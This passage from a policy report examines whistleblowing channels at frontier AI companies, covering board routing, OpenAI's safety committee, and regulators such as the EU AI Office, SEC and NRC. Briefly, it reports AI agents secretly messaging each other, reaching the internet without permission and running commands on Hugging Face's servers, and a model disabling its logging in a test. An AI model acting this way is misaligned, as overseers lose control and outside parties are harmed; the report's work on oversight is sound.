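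Some employees may want a technical opinion before they accuse anyone. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. An employee who learns that her concern rests on a misunderstanding can drop it before a colleague is investigated.

### Malicious reports

A rival for promotion could use an anonymous channel to damage a colleague at little personal risk. The main protection is to treat a report as a reason to look for evidence and never as proof on its own. Checking the logs will disprove a false claim that a test result is missing, although the investigation may still be unpleasant for the colleague.

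Penalties can deter some false reports. OpenAI does not protect anyone who raises a concern they know is false or misleading, and EU member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information. It is essential that penalties apply only to people who knew their report was false, because employees with honest but incomplete evidence would stay silent if a company punished every report it could not substantiate. Punishing someone requires knowing who lied, so the threat is weak against a person who has hidden their identity well.

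*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) identifies harm both from acting on false tips and from ignoring true ones. Penalising organisations over false tips creates an incentive for wrongdoing, presumably because good behaviour no longer keeps them out of trouble. When an authority ignores true tips, people stop sending them. An authority needs enough staff to sort tips carefully, and the paper cites criticism that the SEC receives tens of thousands a year for a team of only 30 to 50 people. Even 20,000 tips would be 400 for each member of a team of 50.

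### An accuser nobody can question

The person who wrote the release report may object that he cannot defend himself against someone he cannot identify. An accuser's identity can matter a great deal, for example if she has a grudge or was not present. Article 22 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive, quoted in Better Regulation's *Article 22 Measures for the protection of persons concerned* (2019), gives accused people the presumption of innocence, the right to be heard and the right to see their file. It also requires authorities to protect their identity during an investigation. ASIC says companies should tell an accused employee about the allegation as fairness requires and before taking any action, and later tell him the outcome.

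The accused employee can fully challenge a case based on logs and drafts without knowing who told the investigator where to look, but not one that rests on the engineer's memory of him saying "leave that one out" in a conversation. In that situation, the company should either persuade her to be identified or not discipline him, though it can still correct the release report.

She need not go straight from being anonymous to facing him in a hearing. She could reveal her identity in stages and decide separately whether to take each one:

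1. She stays anonymous and answers questions through the mailbox.
2. She tells an outside lawyer her name, and the lawyer confirms to the company that she had access to the test.
3. She tells the investigator her name in confidence, so that the investigator can question her directly.
4. The accused learns her name, but only if a decision about his job depends on her word.

At each stage, the reporter should learn who will receive her name and what the company can still do if she refuses to share it. She cannot undo the disclosure, so the investigator should first try every way of testing the claim that doesn't need her name. Some reporters will probably agree to share theirs. Only 13% of the whistleblowers covered by *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* sought anonymity, though the paper attributes this to sampling bias and psychological distress.

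A confidential reporter's name can sometimes be disclosed without her consent. The current text of the directive (EUR-Lex, 2024) allows this in investigations and court cases, including to protect the rights of the accused, but the reporter must normally receive a written explanation first.

### Trade secrets and hazardous details

Companies can reasonably worry that safety reports sent through a new channel could leak valuable training methods or instructions that would help someone build a weapon. Most reports, however, can identify the evidence without including it. For example, "Run 14, biology test, answer 6" is enough for an investigator with access to find a dangerous answer without it leaving the company's systems. The reporting form should therefore have a field for the location of the evidence before the option to attach files.

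The case manager can also limit who sees what. A director who needs to know that a model gave a dangerous answer doesn't need to read the answer, and one cleared specialist can confirm what it contains. ASIC advises companies not to send case documents to a printer or email address that other staff can use.

The directive, as published on EUR-Lex, also covers reports made outside the company. Authorities may not use or disclose trade secrets beyond what proper follow-up requires. A reporter who follows the directive is not liable for revealing information if she reasonably believed it was necessary to expose a breach. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless that was a crime in itself. These rules give an employee a reason to send only what she needs to prove her claim.

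### When a company stops at "insufficient information"

A company can avoid investigating an awkward report by calling it too vague. OpenAI warns that it might not be able to take a vague report of misconduct further. Sometimes this is unavoidable, because investigators can do little with a claim like "management is hiding something" if the person who sent it never returns to the mailbox to answer questions.

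Giving up early can be expensive, though. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home security company whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. Before 2014, nobody adequately investigated the allegations that included usable information. One theft scheme prompted more than seven calls over two years and cost the company over $100,000. The manager thought ADT might have lost only $7,000 if it had properly investigated the first call.

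Before a company closes a case for lack of information, the case manager should have to check any record the report mentions, post specific questions in the mailbox and allow a fixed period, such as two weeks, for a reply. The closing note should list what was missing, so that the reporter can supply it later. The file should remain searchable, because a later, more detailed report may clarify a vague one. ASIC notes that a company can investigate without being able to contact the reporter if the report contains enough information.

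### Testing the channel itself

Outsiders can test a channel by using it. In the field study that found obstacles at one in five companies, Soltes sent each firm four inquiries, about accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination. More than 90% responded in good time, which suggests that companies ignore their hotlines less often than critics claim. But some firms that he predicted would have weak internal controls approved the conduct in the bribery inquiry without asking for more information.

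Soltes also found that 13% of firms explicitly discouraged anonymity. These firms were more likely to have recent violations and predicted control weaknesses, so the companies with the most problems to report may be the least welcoming to anonymous reporters. Auditors do not normally check whether hotlines work, and historically regulators have not either. Soltes suggested that the FBI could test a company's hotline by calling it.

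A prompt reply doesn't prove that anyone can investigate. To test that, an AI company could, with the agreement of a few directors, let an outside auditor create a fictional test run, leave its result out of a practice release report and send an anonymous tip about it. The case manager would pass only by finding the omission without revealing to the team that a tip had arrived. The exercise should accuse no real person, and the auditor should explain it to everyone involved soon afterwards.

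A deadline for testing a claim helps only if it fits the danger. OpenAI's 30-day target for misconduct claims would be too slow for a warning about a model due to launch on Friday, so a company should set a shorter limit based on the launch date. If it cannot finish testing the claim by then, a named executive should decide in writing whether to delay the launch.

The reporter should also be able to appeal. ASIC recommends a review by an officer who does not handle reports, with the findings going to the board or one of its committees. The reviewer need not reopen a case that colleagues investigated properly unless new information could change the result. An anonymous reporter could appeal through the mailbox. Fairness requires an appeal for the accused as well.

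Companies can learn from the people who use their channels. ASIC's *Good practices for handling whistleblower disclosures* (2023) covers seven Australian firms. Some asked whistleblowers for feedback and gave staff written guides for sorting reports and talking to the people who make them. The firms reviewed their policies at intervals of six months to three years. The regulator chose firms likely to have well-developed programmes, so they are models to copy rather than examples of normal practice.

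In OpenAI's policy, AIWI found no mention of performance indicators or regular reporting on the channel's use. The figures below would let outsiders follow a channel over time, though each can mislead if read alone. They combine suggestions from AIWI and ASIC with a few additions.

| Figure to publish | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received, and the share that were anonymous | Whether staff use the channel | A low number can mean few problems or little trust |
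| Outcomes, with facts and judgements counted separately | Whether the company ever finds against itself | The company decides what counts as substantiated |
| Cases closed for lack of information | Whether investigators give up early | Some reports really are too vague |
| Time to the first reply and to a decision | Whether cases stall | Hasty closures improve the average |
| Appeals made and upheld | How often first decisions were wrong | Reporters who have lost hope don't appeal |
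| Retaliation complaints, and reporters who later left | Whether it is safe to report | The company cannot tell which leavers reported anonymously |

A company that receives only a few safety reports a year could publish ranges instead of exact numbers. An outside auditor could read a sample of the closed files, with identifying details removed, and publish an opinion on whether the investigations were thorough enough.

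## How should reports reach the board?

An urgent safety report should go to compliance staff and to an independent director at the same time. If only staff receive it, they may decide that no director needs to see it. It shouldn't go to every director, because one of them may be the person accused in it.

### What a board can and cannot do

A company's directors choose and can overrule its chief executive, so they can order a delay that a safety team could only request. But most directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from its executives. Some directors are executives themselves. Sam Altman, for example, sits on the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit and the business it controls.

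A warning can also fail to reach any executive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one team noticed in late May that an AI agent was leaving messages for other agents in a software store, and that agents had reached the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not know that the agents had built a way to communicate. OpenAI resumed testing, and by 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. A worried member of the team could have given directors about six weeks' notice, but only through a route that didn't depend on those leaders.

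Reaching the directors is not always enough, because a board that acts on a secret report needs evidence it can soon show to others. In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent only the independent directors a long memo criticising Altman. He later testified that he feared Altman would make the matter disappear. The board dismissed Altman that November and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The directors had shown staff and investors almost none of their evidence.

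### Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The closest legal precedent came out of the Enron scandal. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, sent an unsigned letter about Enron's accounts to its chairman and chief executive, Kenneth Lay. Lay passed the matter to the company's regular law firm, which had worked on some of the deals she questioned. The firm concluded that a wider independent investigation was unnecessary, and Enron filed for bankruptcy less than two months later.

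Section 301, which Congress passed the following year, sends such complaints to each listed company's audit committee instead. The committee must set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to submit concerns anonymously. Its members must be directors who take no fees from the company beyond their pay for board service. The committee may hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense.

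The SEC left each company to design its own procedures. An audit committee can let compliance staff or lawyers read complaints first and summarize them for the committee, so an employee's complaint may still pass through the people she distrusts.

Researchers don't know how much good section 301 has done, because no similar companies were exempt from it and could serve as a comparison. They also don't know how seriously audit committee members take anonymous allegations, because the best-known experiment on this question relied on unreliable data. But thousands of companies have made a board committee responsible for anonymous complaints under the law without becoming unmanageable.

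A safety committee would also find it harder to check a report than an audit committee does. An audit committee appoints and oversees the company's outside auditor, who already has access to the accounts and can check a complaint. AI companies have no equivalent auditor who reviews model tests and has a standing right to see every log, so a safety committee may have to ask the accused managers for the evidence.

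OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Section 301 would then apply to the company, but it covers only complaints about accounting and auditing.

### Sending reports through compliance or legal staff

Unlike directors, staff know where the company keeps its records, can remove details that identify the reporter, and can keep disputes over office manners from reaching the board. But they also answer to the chief executive, directly or through a few managers.

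Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that lawyers have a further conflict, because they may later have to defend the company against the person reporting. But their duty is to the company rather than its chief executive. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a company lawyer who knows that an officer is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial harm must normally refer the matter to a higher authority in the company, if necessary the board. This rule helps an engineer who reports an unlawful false statement much more than one who reports a lawful but dangerous launch.

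When employees talk to the company's lawyers, the attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, which can waive it without asking them. The privilege covers the communication, not the underlying facts, so a court could still order the company to produce a test log even if it could not see the lawyer's memo about the log. Companies can limit the problems this can cause by having investigators record the facts separately from any legal advice.

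Legal privilege is a poor reason to keep a report from the board, because directors can normally see the legal advice their company receives. OpenAI's case is more complicated because its safety committee belongs to the nonprofit, a separate legal entity. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, calls on the company to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.

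### Sending reports straight to a committee chair

An independent chair can read a report before any executive knows it exists, and then decide whom to ask. But, as with the phone line in Saunders's bad example, everything depends on one part-time director, who may be travelling, may not understand the test in question, or may be a friend of the chief executive.

A second independent director should therefore receive the same report automatically. The chair also needs somebody to investigate the report. If the chair emails the head of testing to ask for one log, the head of testing will know that somebody has complained. A committee with its own investigator and permanent read access to test records could check the log without asking for it.

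### Sending reports to every director

Simultaneous delivery, which Saunders favoured, makes it very difficult for one director to bury a report. The risk of overload is smaller than it may seem. At the median rate in NAVEX's data, a company with 4,000 staff would receive about 66 reports a year. If each took 20 minutes to read, a director would spend 22 hours a year on them, or about 11 hours if staff removed the half that concerned workplace conduct. An unusually anxious workforce might send several times as many reports, and technical ones take longer to understand.

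The bigger problem with emailing a report to the whole board is that each director may assume another will deal with it. The chief executive usually gets a copy too, and can explain the matter away before the other directors have seen any evidence. He may also recognise the writer, since he is the director most likely to remember who objected to a launch.

### If the report accuses the chief executive or the usual recipient

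A simple fix is for the form to ask who should not see the report, and for the system to exclude those people before sending it. SB 53's exception for accused officers works on a similar principle. But the fix fails when the reporter doesn't know who was responsible. The engineer whose result is missing from the release report cannot tell whether a junior editor or the chief executive removed it. The first copy of a report about a coming release should therefore go only to people with no role in approving that release.

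If the accused is the chief executive, neither his subordinates nor the company's regular law firm should run the investigation. The committee should hire outside investigators, as section 301 allows an audit committee to do, and preserve the records before telling him. He is still entitled to hear the allegation and answer it. If the accused is the committee's chair, the second independent director should take over.

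AIWI found that OpenAI's policy lacks a direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. Such a route would be especially useful to someone whose complaint about an executive had gone to that executive's subordinates.

### A report 14 days before a release

Suppose the engineer's report arrives two weeks before the model goes on sale. An investigator needs one day to check the logs and four to have a specialist rerun the test. The man who wrote the release report then gets two days to answer. This takes seven days in total, so the company can finish before the sale date if somebody starts in the first week.

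If compliance staff receive the report and act at once, they could bring the committee a finished case on day 8. That would be the best result, because the directors would have evidence and not just an accusation. But OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns has no deadline, and Compliance may conclude that the right people have already made the decision. The model would then go on sale without any director knowing about the missing result.

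A committee chair who reads the report on the first day can order the same seven days of work and still have nearly a week to decide. But a chair who has no investigator might spend half of the two weeks finding one.

If all the directors receive the report on the first day, the chief executive could call off the release that afternoon. He could also tell his colleagues that the test was faulty, and he might be right. The independent directors would have to choose someone to lead an inquiry. If the inquiry took more than a week, they would have to decide before the evidence was complete.

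| | Compliance staff first | Committee chair first | All directors at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an independent director learns of it | Day 8 if staff act quickly; possibly never | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| When the chief executive learns of it | When staff tell him | When the chair tells him | Day 1 |
| Likeliest failure | Staff close the case without telling the board | The chair is absent or has nobody to investigate | Nobody takes charge, or the accused answers first |

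When directors learn of a report matters as much as the route it takes to them. Suppose they receive only a quarterly summary, the minimum under SB 53. If the report arrives on a random day in a 91-day quarter, and the release is 14 days later, the chance that the next summary comes before the release is 14 in 91, or about 15%. On average, the directors would wait about 45 days and learn of the missing result about a month after the model went on sale.

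A 30-day update goes to the reporter, not the directors. At OpenAI it applies only to reports of misconduct. In this case, the engineer could receive it 16 days after the release that her report had failed to prevent.

Only immediate notice gives directors a chance to act. The objection is that they would read an untested accusation about a colleague. The first notice can avoid most of that harm by leaving out names: "Someone alleges that a biology test result is missing from the release report. We are checking the logs and will write again on Thursday." Quarterly summaries are still useful because they let directors notice patterns, such as four teams complaining about the same manager.

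### Who could delay the release?

Executives can act on a safety warning fastest. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its researchers had voiced, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had been due out in October, so managers who accept a warning can stop a launch at a late stage.

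Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised the decision but worried that a company was making it alone. OpenAI announced the delay the day before a conference for developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. A chief executive under such pressure may be less receptive to the next warning, especially if it comes from somebody he can't question.

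The people with relevant expertise below the executives mostly give advice. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's policy lets Compliance escalate a concern but gives it no power to hold a release. If the company's leaders refuse to hold the release, the engineer's report must reach the committee or the full board to have any effect.

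### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

On paper, this committee is the strongest board body at any frontier AI company for which details are public. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, turning its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) that the nonprofit controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the committee belongs to the nonprofit and has these powers:

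- It oversees safety and security in developing and releasing models, with a right of approval secured by a contract between the nonprofit and the business.
- It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where the company's risk thresholds would permit release.
- Its chair cannot be a director of the business, but may attend that board's meetings and must receive the information that board receives about AI safety.

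The second power would help the engineer because the committee could hold the release to find out what happened to her result, without her having to show that the model had crossed a threshold. The committee's members and the business's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions. The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

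Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, said the agreement envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee (KPBS, 2025). Testimony from its chair, Zico Kolter, offers some evidence that it has played one. He said in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models too. A chair who received the engineer's report might therefore delay a release just by asking for the missing log, without a vote.

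The committee's independence from the business is weaker than its powers suggest. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the board of the business, so every other committee member must sit on both boards. The conditions in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave OpenAI a year to have at least two nonprofit directors, including the chair, who were not on the business's board. With weeks left, OpenAI had not named the second. It had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

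A second nonprofit-only director would be the obvious person to receive a copy of each urgent report and to take over if the report was about Kolter.

Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The campaigners opposed the restructuring and have an interest in finding faults, but they credited the committee for the delays. OpenAI could answer them by publishing the approval contract and the committee's budget.

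Kolter's right to information covers only what the business's board receives. If Compliance closes an anonymous report without telling that board, his right does not cover it. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee in May or June about the agents' unauthorised messages. OpenAI said that the committee was overseeing its review of the break-in, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), but by then Hugging Face had already reported the attack.

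OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test run. After the most severe automated alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. There is no comparable deadline for responding to an employee's warning, even though a person may notice a danger that no monitor was built to detect.

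A clearer account of where their reports go would also help employees. The January 2026 policy describes the committee as part of "the Company's Board of Directors" but doesn't explain that it belongs to the nonprofit's board, not the business's. For Europe, OpenAI's governance framework gives oversight of systemic risk to a separate board at OpenAI Ireland Limited.

### Anthropic's board and its Trust

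Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and which can elect some of its directors and, over time, a majority, according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*. Anthropic shares its Risk Reports with both the board and the Trust.

Anthropic describes the Trust as having power over who sits on the board, not over individual releases. If trustees learned of the engineer's missing result 14 days before a launch, they could press the directors to act. They could also elect different directors later, but probably too late to affect that model. The board could order a delay. Its members include the chief executive and the president, so a report that accuses either of them should go to a Trust-elected director with no management role.

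The trustees would be a sensible second recipient because they have no shares whose value depends on the launch, and they could ask the board what it had done about the report. Anthropic could add a few words to its rule for reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer so that it also covers reports about the chief executive and specifies an independent director.

### The boards above Google DeepMind and xAI

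Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose directors also oversee search, advertising and driverless cars, so they have to divide their attention between those businesses and a report about one model. Alphabet could, at little cost, accept safety reports through its existing system for anonymous accounting complaints. When Transformer asked Alphabet and Meta in late 2025 whether they would publish their AI whistleblowing policies, neither replied.

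Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, sit on its board and together control most of the shareholder votes. The other directors can investigate the chief executive and recommend his removal, but they could not resist both founders for long.

Elon Musk is chief executive of SpaceX, which xAI is now part of, and controls its shareholder votes. Independent directors can ask for logs, hire investigators and put their objections on record, but they cannot expect to overrule Musk, who could replace them. An xAI employee whose report is about one of Musk's decisions therefore gains less by reaching a director than an OpenAI employee would, and has more reason to send the report to a regulator as well.

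## What can regulators do with an anonymous report?

A regulator can demand records that a company would not show an anonymous employee. Some regulators, including the European Union's AI Office, can also take a model off the market. California's Attorney General can investigate and sue an AI company that breaks state law, but has no clear power to act on a danger that involves no violation.

### California's Attorney General

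California's Attorney General runs a telephone hotline for whistleblowers in every industry. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covered employees can also use it to report a catastrophic risk even if no law has been broken. Luskin found it unclear whether the law's "Attorney General" is California's or the federal one, but its reference to the state hotline strongly suggests California's.

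The hotline is mainly a referral service. California's *Labor Code section 1102.7* requires the Attorney General to refer each call to "the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation". *Dropping a Dime in California*, a 2010 blog post on corporate law, transcribed the recording that callers then heard, which advised them to notify a suitable agency and offered a staff member who could tell them which one. Referral works for complaints about unpaid wages or pollution, which have their own agencies. For frontier AI, the most suitable office is probably the Attorney General's, because only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties.

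Neither law requires callers to give their names. If a caller gives hers, the hotline law requires the Attorney General and the agency to keep her identity and her employer's name confidential "during the initial review". LawAI overlooked this rule when it wrote that California's external channels have no confidentiality requirement. But the rule does not cover what happens after the initial review, so a caller is safer withholding her name than relying on the rule.

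The state also has no legal duty to reply. A covered employee who reports through her company's channel should get monthly updates, but one who calls the Attorney General may never hear back. The law doesn't require an anonymous mailbox either, so an investigator who needs to know which test run the engineer on the team of six meant may have to wait for her to call again.

The Attorney General's office may also struggle to understand the answer. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that he had announced plans to hire an AI expert. They cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a frontier company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded AIWI, and the article does not give the number of respondents.

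The office has shown it will use its legal powers against a frontier developer. In August 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The break-in was already public, and nothing suggests that an insider's report prompted the investigation. But an insider could make such an investigation much more effective by telling investigators which documents to demand.

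No official count of AI whistleblower reports exists for 2026. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised totals of the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed.

### California's Office of Emergency Services

California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) collects reports of critical safety incidents. Companies and members of the public can submit them confidentially through a portal, according to OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. SB 53 requires OES to review the companies' reports but only permits it to review the public's, so an employee who uses the portal has no guarantee that anyone will consider her report.

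The portal is also for reporting incidents, not warnings. In the engineer's case, a model switched off its logging during a test, which is not a critical safety incident if the test was designed to provoke that behaviour. If her company had hidden a real incident, she could tell OES, and LawAI thought California's older whistleblower law would protect her because OES is a government agency. But SB 53 does not list OES among the bodies to which a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken.

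OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. It can pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. Ganz and Koch argued that OES could also force companies to assess their models more thoroughly by specifying what the assessments must contain. The statute only weakly supports this. It lets OES set up the system through which companies submit summaries of risks from internal use, but companies can propose their own schedule, and the statute does not expressly let OES decide what they must test.

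Members of the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and even legislators' copies may be redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from these requests. The exemption makes it harder for outsiders to judge how the state responds, but it also stops an employer from obtaining an anonymous report this way and studying its style to identify the author.

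### The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool

The European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The nonprofit AIWI, which had advised on the channel's policies, called it the first of its kind in the world (*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced*, 2025).

The tool is for people with a professional connection to an AI provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). People outside the EU can use it too, but EU law probably won't protect an engineer in San Francisco from retaliation. Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language and attach documents. They can then use a secure inbox to follow the case and answer questions without giving their names (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

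Three designated staff members receive all reports, and they need a reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI thought the rules looked promising but could not check whether the office follows them.

Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* shows that the Commission's whistleblower tool runs at an integrityline.app address, not on the Commission's own website. The tool's certified encryption protects what a reporter writes but not her internet address, so she has the same reason to use Tor as she would with a company's hotline.

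The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 working days (almost three weeks) whether it is the right body for the case. It gives feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These deadlines are too slow for the engineer if her company plans to release the model in two weeks, because the model could be released before the AI Office has to tell her whether it can take her case. The office may move faster in an emergency, but it doesn't promise to.

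The Commission also has a complaints tool for the general public, which requires a name and contact details. The tool does not accept complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. Those articles set out the duties of providers of general-purpose models, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. An outsider therefore cannot use the tool to report that a frontier company skipped a safety evaluation, but an insider can report this anonymously through the whistleblower tool.

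The Commission does not appear to have published how many people have used the whistleblower tool.

### What the AI Office can do next

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models against any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. It can do four things with increasing force:

1. It can demand documents and information.
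2. It can evaluate a model itself and require access to it.
3. It can require changes, restrict the model's sale or have the company withdraw it.
4. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore face a fine of €1.2 billion. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

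The power to demand information also helps protect anonymous reporters. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. If every provider gets the same long questionnaire, the AI Office can include a question prompted by one insider without revealing that anyone at her company has reported a concern. A letter to one company about one missing test would be much more likely to expose her.

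Insiders can also help the AI Office check what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. An insider could use the whistleblower tool to tell the AI Office about such an incident before the company announces it.

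The EU regulator's small staff may limit how many anonymous reports it can pursue. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the new enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### The SEC's programme: anonymity through a lawyer

The SEC has the best-known system for paying anonymous whistleblowers, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act. Anyone may send the SEC a tip without a name, but an anonymous tipster who wants an award must act through a lawyer:

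1. She fills in the SEC's form, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to her lawyer.
2. The lawyer checks her identity, keeps the signed copy and submits the tip without her name.
3. SEC staff decide whether to investigate and send any questions to the lawyer.
4. If the case brings penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice. She then has 90 days to claim between 10% and 30% of the money collected.
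5. She tells the SEC who she is before it pays her, but the SEC does not publish her name.

The SEC can demand documents, take testimony under oath and bring cases that end in large fines. It usually tells tipsters little during investigations, which can take years.

The lawyer does much of what a membership proof and an anonymous mailbox would do. He can confirm that his client works for the company and pass on questions for as long as the case lasts. AI regulators could accept tips from lawyers on the same terms without building any software.

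Paying for those lawyers would be harder. Many SEC whistleblowers pay theirs with a share of the award, but neither California nor the AI Office offers awards for safety reports. Copying the SEC's formula would do little in California, because it pays out only when penalties exceed $1 million, and SB 53 caps the penalty for a single violation at that amount. A public fund for legal advice would be more useful to an AI employee than a percentage of such small fines.

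The SEC also reduces the pressure to choose between an internal report and an external one. If an employee reports to her company first and then to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her tip as if it had arrived on the date of her internal report. If the company investigates and passes its findings to the SEC, she can get credit for those too. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule with a much shorter deadline, since many models go from final testing to release in less than 120 days.

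Employees of AI companies can already report a company to the SEC if it has misled investors, even if the company is private. In July 2024 it emerged that OpenAI insiders had anonymously asked the SEC, with a lawyer's help, to investigate whether the company's agreements unlawfully discouraged staff from talking to regulators. The SEC also accepts tips from abroad, and people outside the United States received 20% of its whistleblower awards in 2021, according to AIWI. But the SEC's job is to protect investors, so it might have no grounds to act against a company that accurately disclosed a terrible risk to them.

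Awards may also attract a very large number of tips. The SEC received almost 25,000 in its 2024 financial year, but more than 14,000 came from two people. An AI regulator could limit this problem with the one-time tags described earlier, which show that many reports share an author without identifying that person.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission: when to ask the operator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a closer match for AI safety because it handles warnings about technical hazards before anyone is hurt. It defines an allegation as an unproven claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in an activity it regulates, so a worker can report that a cooling system is inadequate without identifying a broken rule.

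Nuclear plant workers can report a concern anonymously to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by phone, in writing, or by speaking to one of the inspectors stationed at each plant. A coordinator records the claim, and a review board of managers and specialists normally meets within 30 days to decide what to do, or sooner if the danger is urgent. The board can send inspectors, ask the NRC's investigators to look into deliberate wrongdoing, or ask the plant's operator for information in writing.

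The NRC writes to named reporters to confirm that it has understood their concern, updates them if the case takes many months, and explains the outcome. Anonymous reporters usually get none of these letters because the NRC has nowhere to send them. They also cannot correct a misunderstanding or object before the NRC contacts their employer. An anonymous mailbox, like the one in the EU's tool, would solve most of these problems.

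Asking the operator saves the NRC time and uses the knowledge of people who run the plant. It can also expose the reporter or warn the culprit. The NRC's rules therefore generally rule it out in these circumstances:

- The operator could work out who made the allegation from the details it would need, and the reporter has not agreed to this.
- The allegation is against the managers who would receive the request.
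- Telling the operator could compromise an inspection or investigation.
- The information came from another government agency that does not want it released.

Before asking an operator to investigate an allegation, the NRC also considers how well the operator has handled earlier ones. If it does ask, it expects the investigator to be qualified and independent of the disputed work, and NRC staff then assess the operator's response. The NRC may contact the operator even if doing so might reveal who the reporter is, when there is an overriding danger to the public.

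Under these rules, a regulator would probably not forward the engineer's report about a missing test result directly to her company. Only six people knew of the result, so the report could identify her, and the managers who approved the release might be the ones to respond. The regulator could instead request the logs of all 40 tests in the release or send its own specialist.

The Millstone plant in Connecticut shows that the nuclear system can fail even with inspectors on site. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer there, objected that the plant was moving hot fuel into its storage pool in ways its licence did not allow. When he went to the NRC, he learned that its staff had known about the practice for years. The inspectors at the plant had come to accept it. After his story appeared on the cover of Time in 1996, the NRC ordered the plant's owner to hire an independent third party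 to oversee how it handled employees' safety concerns.

AI regulators are in a weaker position than the NRC. They have no inspectors stationed inside AI companies, and California cannot suspend a company's licence because AI developers don't need one. They could still adopt the NRC's written conditions for contacting the company, which require no new powers.

### The five authorities compared

| | How a report arrives | Can it be anonymous? | Who handles it first | Main powers | What the reporter hears |
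|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Telephone hotline | The law does not require a name | The Attorney General's staff, who refer calls onward | Subpoenas; lawsuits over breaches of law | No reply required |
| California's OES | Online portal | Confidential; the law does not require a name | OES staff, if they review it | Passing reports to other parts of government | No reply required |
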